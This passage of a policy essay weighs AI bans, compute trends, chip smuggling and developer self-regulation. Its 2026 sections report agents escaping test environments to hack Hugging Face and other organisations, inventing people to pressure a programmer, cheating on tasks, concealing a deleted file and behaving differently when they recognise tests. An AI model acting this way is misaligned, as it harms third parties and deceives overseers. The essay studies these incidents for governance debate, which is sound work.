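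People who argue that restrictions would push AI work out of sight can still support some regulation. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, Kurzweil (2024) thought it very difficult to restrict any fundamental AI ability usefully, but he found the European Union's AI Act encouraging. He expected early rules to contain mistakes that legislators could correct.

### Four places the work could go

Prisco's China and Yudkowsky's hacker in a basement would need very different things, and a government would have very different chances of noticing them.

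| Where the work continues | What it needs | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Another country | Chips, electricity, engineers and a government that allows the work | Large data centres and some of the trade in chips |
| An illegal group | Chips, money and skilled people who keep quiet | Very little if the group is small |
| A military programme | Public money and an exemption from the rules | Perhaps the buildings and part of the budget |
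| Unreleased models inside a company | Nothing the company does not already have | The data centre, but not what its chips are doing |

China is the only country close enough to take the lead in AI soon. It has the engineers and the electricity, but far fewer advanced chips. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

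China is well behind in computing capacity, but it could still do dangerous AI work. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the Tennessee site at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Horinger therefore has about 105,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about four weeks.

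Outsiders could estimate Horinger's capacity, so a big data centre is hard to hide even in a secretive country. China's total computing capacity is much less certain. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as minimums because so little information is available.

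An illegal group has a harder time starting. It can't advertise for engineers or sign a contract for a power station, and anyone it recruits could report it. Stealing a finished model would be much easier than training one, and anyone can already download published models. Criminals are therefore more likely to use AI that someone else trained than to build the first superintelligence, at least while training needs tens of thousands of chips.

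A government that banned private work might make an exception for its own armed forces. Kurzweil notes that by 2024 every major military power except China had declined to support a campaign to ban autonomous weapons, and that China supported a ban only on using them, not developing them. National inspectors work for the same government as the soldiers, so they might have no right to enter a military site. Foreign inspectors or spies would then have to find out what was happening there.

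Work can also disappear from view without moving. The imaginary company whose model gave better advice on growing a virus might fail to get a licence to release it. If the law covers only release, the company can still use the model to write software, advise its directors or design the next model. This improves safety because novices can't use the model to grow a virus. But the company could still lose control of it or have it stolen, and the public might never learn that it existed. A legislature can reduce this problem by requiring approval before training, or by requiring companies to report what they use internally.

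Ordinary safety rules give companies little reason to go abroad. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a developer that already has one in the United States is unlikely to leave it to avoid spending $30 million a year on testing and legal work. The objection that AI work will move to other countries applies mainly to bans and to licences that regulators hardly ever grant.

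### Falling computing needs

Yudkowsky expected better computers to let smaller and smaller groups build AI, but so far the leading developers have used them for larger training runs. According to Epoch AI, the computing power used to train the most advanced language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, and the largest data centres now use almost a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A government that wanted to stop the largest training runs would therefore know which data centres to inspect.

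Reaching a given level of ability takes less computing power every year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) used the cost of running openly available models to estimate that the models' methods become about three times as efficient each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with two other estimates, and all three imply that the computing power needed halves every six to eight months. If the number of operations needed for training falls by two-thirds each year, a training run that takes 10²⁶ operations now will take about 4 × 10²³ in five years.

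A group that wants to stay hidden would need roughly a megawatt of power, less than many factories use, to run 1,000 H100s at 40% of full speed.

| Yearly fall in the operations needed | Operations needed after five years | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 7.9 years |
| Twofold | 3 × 10²⁴ | 90 days |
| Threefold | 4 × 10²³ | 12 days |
| Tenfold | 10²¹ | 42 minutes |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with a likely range from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches a higher figure by tracking the least computing power any model has needed to reach each level of ability. After five years at that rate, the run would take less than a second, so it is hard to believe that a rate close to this could last that long.

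A hidden group may gain less than the table suggests. Epoch AI argues that much of the progress may come from better training data, on which companies spend billions of dollars. Stronger models produce some of that data, and training a smaller model on their output is very cheap. A hidden group could catch up with existing models this way, but after a worldwide ban it would have no stronger models to learn from.

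Some methods also help large projects much more than small ones. In experiments described by Epoch AI, the transformer, the design used in modern language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that trend continued, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient at 10²³, though that estimate is far outside the range tested. To the extent that progress comes from such methods, someone with few chips can't take full advantage of it.

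Efficiency gains also make compute thresholds less useful. If a law applies only above 10²⁶ operations and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, in five years a developer just below the threshold could build something that would take 2.4 × 10²⁸ operations today. The legislature could keep up by lowering the threshold to 4 × 10²³. But 100 H100s could perform that many operations in about four months. Those chips would have cost about $3 million in 2025, and if performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, equally powerful ones will cost a little over $400,000 in 2030. Inspectors would then have to check universities and fairly small businesses.

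MIRI proposes a research ban to slow this process. Without something like it, a compute threshold can keep the most advanced systems under control for some years, but it can't permanently keep a fixed level of ability out of reach.

### What chip smuggling shows

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so there is now some evidence of how well such controls work. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That would be a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. The true figure could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been detected.

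Epoch AI reached this estimate in two ways. The researchers added up the chips in criminal charges and news investigations, then allowed for false allegations and undiscovered cases, which gave about 530,000. They also estimated the number of sellers in China and how much each sold, which gave about 700,000. The two methods share some sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

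More evidence emerged in 2026. In March, American agents arrested a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accused of helping to divert billions of dollars' worth of servers to China (Fortune, 2026). China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that nine people, including an Nvidia manager, were charged in Taiwan in August over 130 advanced servers. Epoch AI also noticed that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

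Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that the chips were reaching China this way. He also said Nvidia had followed the rules and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

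Prisco could reasonably cite this smuggling as evidence that restricted work moves elsewhere. If only 1% of the smuggled chips, about 6,600, were gathered in one place, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over 14 months. The controls have still kept China far behind the United States, and American officials never needed them to stop every chip. Officials who wanted to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence could tolerate much less smuggling.

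The smugglers also had an advantage they would lose under a worldwide agreement. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers could look for customers fairly openly once they had smuggled the chips in. If the Chinese government signed a treaty and meant to keep it, its police would be looking for those dealers. If it meant to cheat instead, it would not need smugglers to hide the work from its own police, and other countries would be dealing with a government that was secretly breaking a treaty, as they have before.

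### The secret Soviet programme

Joy's "shining example" of relinquishment was biological weapons. The United States gave them up without waiting for other countries, because its leaders realised that rogue states and terrorists could easily copy weapons that would take enormous effort to create. Most governments later joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling them.

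The Soviet Union helped create the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it from the start. Over the next two decades its biological weapons programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a weapons programme but got detailed evidence only when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

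This supports the warning that a ban can leave dangerous work to people who ignore it. But the Soviet Union already had biological weapons before the treaty, so the programme did not move there from the United States. Kurzweil had feared that terrorists would gain a monopoly on dangerous expertise, whereas after 1972 the people with the most expertise in biological weapons worked for a government that had signed the ban.

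Large AI projects need special power supplies, which makes them harder to hide than anthrax production. But foreigners could see many of Biopreparat's buildings without knowing what was happening inside, and a satellite picture of a data centre wouldn't show what its computers were doing either. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose relies on inspectors, which the convention didn't have. It would also protect whistleblowers, so that someone in Pasechnik's position might not have to flee to another country before speaking out.

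The American decision to give up biological weapons still looks sensible despite the Soviet cheating. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it lost little by having no anthrax. A country might have no such protection against an enemy's superintelligence. Its leaders would be more tempted to cheat, and more afraid that others were cheating, than leaders were in 1972.

### When a leaky ban is worse than none

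On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that under a ban, scientists will keep thinking about better methods in private and some may form underground networks. But they expect research to slow greatly once it loses its legal funding and police start to look for it. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they point out that governments have slowed medicines, housing and nuclear power, often too much in their opinion. They would make exceptions for medical AI under supervision.

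Their examples are good evidence that governments can slow a technology down. But as Yudkowsky recognised in 2001, slowing a technology's use is much easier than preventing its invention. Other countries kept building reactors while the American nuclear power industry shrank, and this did Americans no harm, but a single superintelligence built abroad could be fatal.

A ban can gain a lot of time even if some developers evade it. If hidden developers needed five years to match today's best model, legal developers without a ban would, on recent trends, be using about 3,100 (5⁵) times as many operations by then, each 243 (3⁵) times as effective. The comparison is crude, since nobody knows whether either trend will last, but it shows that a hidden project could continue and still be far less dangerous than the legal industry it replaced.

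The effect of a ban also depends on how much safer legal developers are than hidden ones. Suppose legal developers would cause a catastrophe with probability *a* if they built the first superintelligence, and hidden developers would cause one with probability *b*. A ban stops everybody with probability *s*, and if it fails, hidden developers build superintelligence first. The chance of catastrophe under the ban is then (1 − *s*) × *b*. The ban reduces the danger only if this is less than *a*, so *s* must be greater than 1 − *a*/*b*.

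| Danger if legal developers are first | Danger if hidden developers are first | The ban must stop everyone with a probability above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 87.5% |
| 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 95% | 99% | 4% |

The percentages are invented, but they explain much of the disagreement. More and Kurzweil trust developers in open societies far more than those outside the law, so they would support a ban only if it were nearly perfect. Yudkowsky took the same view in 2001, when he thought the best researchers might solve the problem. He now thinks nobody can build a superintelligence safely, so letting worse people go first would do almost no extra harm, and even a ban that will probably fail is worth trying.

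The calculation leaves out what people could do with the extra time. Safety researchers might make even hidden projects less dangerous by publishing methods that anyone could use. But Bostrom's point about deaths from disease and ageing counts against any long delay. A partial ban is most likely to do harm if it stops careful developers with a short lead, leaves their closest rivals free to continue and gives nobody the power to inspect those rivals.

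The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes fairly close to that description. Senator Bernie Sanders announced the bill on 3 September 2026, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The summary's definition of superintelligence includes systems that only match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would begin much earlier than Bostrom's definition suggests.

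If Scher and colleagues are right about how far China lags, an American ban alone would delay superintelligence by only about six months. It could do more good if it persuaded the Chinese government to negotiate. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that other governments would have reason to agree, because no country has an interest in building an AI that could wipe out humanity. This is true, but leaders will act on it only if they believe in the danger, and a leader who thinks it is exaggerated may see an American ban as a chance to get ahead.

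## How well have developers managed the risks themselves?

A company that expects its rivals to press ahead has the same reason to hurry as a country in that position. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to work out how much safety competing developers would give up to finish first. Its results weaken the case for leaving safety to developers, even very able ones, though they depend on assumptions that real companies only partly meet.

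### A race between two teams

In the model, several teams compete to build the first true AI, and only the winner matters. Each team's skill is a random number between zero and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses its safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

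A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In a hypothetical race between two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 1, neither team knows how skilled it or its rival is. If both take every precaution, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the AI is certain to be safe. If one team cuts its safety to 0.8, its chance of winning rises to 68%, and its chance of winning with a safe AI is 0.68 × 0.8, or about 54%. Because that is better than 50%, the rival cuts its safety too, and both keep cutting.

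The teams stop cutting safety when a further cut would lose them as much as it gained. A small cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to the team than losing to a rival. But the cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous in cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n* when there are *n* teams. The gain equals the loss when *s* = µ/(*en*), which is 0.5 here. The chance of disaster is then 50%. Each team has only a 25% chance of success, half the chance it had when both were careful, but neither can do better by becoming more careful alone.

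Knowing more usually increases the danger. For example, if each team can see the other's skill, and the first has 0.8 and the second 0.5, the second team would rather abandon nearly all its precautions than lose, because it gains nothing from its rival's success. The first team can be sure of winning only if it limits its own safety to 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If *e* were 0.5, the second team would gain something from a safe victory by its rival and would risk less to prevent one, so the first team could raise its safety to 0.6.

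The formulas give the following chances of disaster. A higher µ means skill matters more, so teams gain less by skimping on safety.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | µ | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
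| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five increases the danger throughout the table, but Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams reduce it when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. The winner is then more likely to be a team so skilled that it had no need to take risks. For most situations, though, they recommended encouraging teams to merge, build trust and agree on precautions.

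When Yudkowsky early on trusted the most capable researchers, he was in effect assuming a high µ, because he expected safety to take so little effort that a careful project would hardly fall behind. In the model, a team's ability makes it careful only if the team has a long lead or would gain very little by skimping on safety.

Real developers have some reasons for caution that the model leaves out. They release new AI systems every few months instead of running a single race, and a company whose system harms its customers loses business. This encourages them to prevent ordinary failures, but gives them much less reason to guard against a disaster that has never happened. Developers also know a lot about one another's abilities, because they publish test scores and outsiders quickly compare them. Kokotajlo's proposal that companies should tell the public what their best systems can do might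 therefore intensify a race, even as it helped outsiders check for danger.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Between 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) used a detailed scoring guide based on these commitments to grade each company on what it had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and 11 of them scored zero. Some of those 11 may have good security that they prefer not to describe, but the public has no evidence of it.

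The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for summer 2025 relied more on judgement. A panel of experts graded seven developers. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, and none of the seven got better than a D for planning how to control AI at or beyond human level. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, which may have influenced its choice of questions. But both studies found large differences between American companies that worked under much the same laws, so the weaker companies could have done better under those laws.

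Developers have also written their own policies on when a model would be too dangerous to train or release, and have changed several of them.

| Date | Developer | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google | Dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Weakened its policy, so that it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
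| May 2025 | Anthropic | Kept its policy, and put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make dangerous weapons |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to stop training models unless it could ensure in advance that its safeguards were adequate |

OpenAI's clause about rivals fits the race model. If a promise lapses when a competitor behaves badly, the least careful competitor can determine whether it holds. Anthropic defended its own change similarly, arguing that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. That may well be true, but the change makes the case much weaker for some people who had cited the earlier promises as a reason not to pass laws. The White House Accord of September 2026 has since added more voluntary commitments.

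### The breaches of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that AI agents had broken into its systems. Agents are models that carry out long tasks by themselves using software tools. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models had left the test environment to look for the answers to the test.

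Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and told the police before it knew who was responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee who said that related incidents had been going on for some time and that the company did not monitor models being tested by default. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signs should have led to a faster response, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026).

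OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, with the earliest break-in in April. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins. Other disclosures followed Anthropic's report.

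| Who | When it became public | What had happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Its models broke into Hugging Face | It locked away the unreleased model involved, tightened its controls and brought in outside reviewers |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Its models broke into three organisations | It stopped its cybersecurity tests and sought a review by METR, an independent evaluator |
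| UK AI Security Institute | 4 August | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet | It stopped the tests and promised live monitoring |
| Meta | Early August | Its model hacked another company | It blamed a mistake in setting up the test |
| Google | Mid-September | Its model broke into three companies' systems in May | It confirmed the breaches after journalists asked |

Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reports that Anthropic found a fourth case in September. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) records that an OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government website for health statistics in June. The site held no personal information, but the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose the incident.

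Several of these cases had the same origin. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI had all used the testing contractor Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding, Irregular's test machines were connected to the internet, while the models' instructions described a closed simulation. Constantin sees this as poor management of a supplier, which is less alarming than four developers separately losing control of their models. That is fair for these cases, but the models that attacked Hugging Face got onto the internet on their own. It is also worrying that four leading developers relied on the same contractor and apparently none of them noticed the problem for two months or more.

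Both companies deserve some credit for replacing their first explanations with less comfortable ones as they investigated. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed alignment as well, because its models had rationalized continuing and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first seen the breach mainly as a security issue, but now thought that models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks had driven it.

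Experts still disagree about which explanation matters more. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of rogue AI hides the decisions of the people who gave agents their tools and access. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, replied in effect that developers have billions of dollars' worth of reasons to prevent such behaviour "and they still can't do it". Stricter testing rules would prevent most of the trouble if Mitchell is right, but if Hobbhahn is, a regulator could make developers more careful and they still wouldn't know how to build a reliable model.

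### The government's testers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, made some of the same mistakes as developers, even though it doesn't sell products or compete with them. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In ten of them, agents took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Nine of the ten involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, about a fifth of that model's 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer programmer into accepting harmful code, but the programmer refused.

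AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off their developers' safeguards to measure their full abilities. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the runs. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and continued until an alarm went off on 28 July. Staff then ended every run within an hour. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but admitted that several cases had come close to causing it.

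Competition, which causes all the problems in the race model, can't explain this. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. A licensing office might easily make the same mistake. The institute did publish a detailed account within a week, whereas Google's case became public about seven weeks after Irregular told the developers.

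### Restraint that no law required

OpenAI had no legal duty to tell the public about the Hugging Face breach. Booth says California and New York require companies to report a safety incident only if it risks harm on the scale set in Anthropic's draft bill, such as more than $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version the legislature passed would have covered the breach, but the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others. If he is right, OpenAI voluntarily made a disclosure that it had lobbied against requiring. It may also have expected the facts to come out, since Hugging Face had gone to the police.

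Anthropic's decision to search its records and publish the results is better evidence of good conduct. At least two of the three organisations didn't know that anyone had broken in, and Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. It searched because of an incident at a rival, published the results even though they were embarrassing, and encouraged other developers to search their own records.

Developers also let outsiders test their models without any law requiring it. AISI gets its access through voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to Shepparton News. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved, and METR's report appeared alongside OpenAI's own in August. But developers can set conditions on this access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic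 and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Companies do have secrets worth protecting, but this control could also let them withhold embarrassing findings.

Some developers have weakened or delayed their models to reduce risk. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the Chinese company removed cyberattack material from the model's training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, while its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot showed real restraint in a close race, but the new model was still much better at hacking than the old one. Moonshot published the model's weights in November, so it can't withdraw the model if criminals start using it.

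OpenAI made a more expensive sacrifice in September. ABC News reports that it paused the training of its most advanced models after finding that its agents had used American government websites in unexpected ways. It then delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers raised safety concerns. Under the race model, we would not expect this from a company with rivals close behind. However, OpenAI acted after two months of bad publicity, when caution may also have been good for business, and it released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November.

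OpenAI had also promised to pause development if a model reached the "critical" level of danger in its safety policy. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts thought the July breach might have reached that level, but that OpenAI had not confirmed it. Nobody outside the company has the authority to decide whether the level has been reached.

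### How often models cheat

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, and cheating is common. When AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Later figures vary greatly between models. On 1 December 2026 the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat while doing ordinary tasks. Each model faces 25 scenarios, with five attempts at every variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

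InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, although Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0%. Freely downloadable models from Nvidia, Moonshot and the Chinese company Z.ai also did badly.

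The low scores show that developers can greatly reduce cheating, at least in tests. OpenAI had the best result less than five months after its models caused the most serious of the breaches, so it may have learned from them. But its competitors could sell models that cheated more than sixty times as often, and a customer who didn't read Gray Swan's results would have had little way to know. Even at a rate of 0.8%, a business that gave GPT-6.2 Astra 100,000 tasks a month would get about 800 cases of cheating, if the rate in everyday use were the same.

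Models may behave differently in tests than in normal use, because they often recognise tests. When Anthropic simulated a situation in which Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions, two newer models took those actions substantially less often, but still at what Anthropic called "concerning rates". They took them only after stating that the environment was simulated. A model that recognises a test might therefore behave worse than usual because nothing seems to be at stake, or better because it is being watched.

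### Employees ask Washington for help

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of competing AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan reports that the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. They wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow progress deliberately across all the leading developers, and asked the American government to support an international effort to create them.

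The statement did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they wanted to be able to pause later but didn't want a pause now. They were most worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control. Anthropic had reported in June that its models already wrote the large majority of the code it added to its own software.

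Amodei could slow Anthropic down without the US government's help, but the race model may explain why he doesn't. In the model, two careful teams each have a 50% chance of success and two reckless teams each have a 25% chance, but a team that is careful alone gives its rival the advantage. Both teams would benefit from an agreement to be careful if each could check that the other was keeping it. Companies can't easily arrange such an agreement themselves, because they don't trust one another with their secrets, and an agreement between competitors to hold back a product may break competition law. A government could appoint inspectors and punish cheating.

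This is a serious admission from people whose employers had mostly managed safety themselves. They wouldn't necessarily accept any regulator the government chose, though, and the previous two months had probably made some of them wary. Nolan describes how officials, with few clear rules, suspended two of Anthropic's models for several weeks under export controls and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

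### No regulated industry to compare

Nobody can test how 2026 would have gone with a licensing office in charge, and no country has had a leading AI industry under strict regulation long enough to compare. Other dangerous industries offer an imperfect comparison. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited systems used in nuclear plants, told Booth that such plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet, and that technology companies have a very different idea of what is safe. OpenAI had called its test environment "highly isolated", although it was connected to a service for downloading software, which a nuclear inspector would probably have objected to. But reactor designs change slowly and engineers understand the physics, while each new AI model can do things its makers have not yet discovered.

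The American government's interventions in 2026 are also poor evidence of how well regulation works, because they controlled which models companies could release, and the breaches happened during tests. The models that attacked Hugging Face included an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. According to Booth, no law governed the security of models that companies used internally.

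The number of breaches disclosed does not show which developers are the most careful. Anthropic found its cases by searching its records, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to disclose. A law requiring every developer to carry out the same search and report the results would make the numbers easier to compare.

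## Would wise judgement govern AI better than bureaucratic rules?

Bureaucratic governance is control by general rules that offices apply through fixed procedures. A law requiring every developer to search its records in the same way would be a simple example. Many transhumanists doubt that such rules can keep up with AI. Some have instead proposed wisdom-based governance, in which people or machines make decisions because others trust their understanding and values.

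Suppose a regulator refuses any model that scores above 30 on a test of advice about growing viruses, and a company's model scores 29. An official following the rule has to approve it, even if the company trained the model to do badly on that particular test. A wise judge could notice the trick and refuse. But a judge could also refuse out of dislike for the company's directors, who would have no rule to cite in their defence.

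### Why officials prefer to say no

Goertzel (2011) complained in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* that regulators are slow, unsophisticated and falling behind technology. Another common complaint is that the public blames officials when something they approved causes a disaster, but rarely when they block something beneficial, because nobody can name the patients a blocked medicine would have saved.

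Officials' concern for their reputation can badly distort their decisions. Suppose an AI medical adviser would save 1,000 lives if it worked and kill 1,000 people if it failed. An official who cared only about lives would approve it whenever the chance of failure, *p*, was below 50%. If blame for a disaster is 50 times as strong as praise for a success, an official who cared only about reputation would approve it only if 50*p* was less than 1 − *p*, so *p* would have to be below about 2%. At a 10% risk, approval would save a net 800 lives on average, but the second official would still refuse.

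The same caution would be right for a system that could do much more harm than good. If failure would kill 50,000 people and success would still save 1,000, approval makes sense only if the chance of failure is below the same 2%. So officials who fear blame may be much too strict with systems that give medical advice, but about as strict as they should be with more dangerous ones. Like the threat of a lawsuit, though, fear of blame gives much less protection against human extinction.

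### The nuclear example

More's example of a harmful regulator is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress created in 1974 to take over safety regulation from an agency that also promoted nuclear power. According to *Radical Optionality*, which argues that governments should prepare to regulate AI, excessive nuclear regulation has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because more nuclear power would have reduced air pollution.

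A rough calculation shows how the number could get so large. Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that air pollution from European coal power killed about 24.5 people per terawatt-hour of electricity. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year, so it would save about 190 lives a year if it replaced coal plants with that death rate. Delaying 50 such reactors by ten years would lead to nearly 100,000 more deaths.

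It is less clear how much of the delay was the NRC's fault. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975, the NRC's first year, as demand for electricity grew more slowly and borrowing became expensive. Much later, the NRC took about four years to approve two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The builders then took more than eleven years to finish them, about seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost.

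The NRC still has little reason to hurry, since it charges applicants by the hour for its reviews. It took six years to certify NuScale's first small reactor design, although it approved a more powerful version in less than two years. The agency does have expertise, with nearly 3,000 staff in 2024, many of them engineers. More's example therefore supports the complaint about slowness much better than the complaint about ignorance.

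### Europe's timetable

AI gives regulators less time to learn. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, so legislators had to add them during negotiations. The Act came into force in August 2024 with different starting dates for different parts, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone some of those dates.

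| Part of the Act | Original start | Latest start under the Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring | February 2025 | No change |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | No change |
| The Commission's power to fine those developers | August 2026 | No change |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
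| Rules for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

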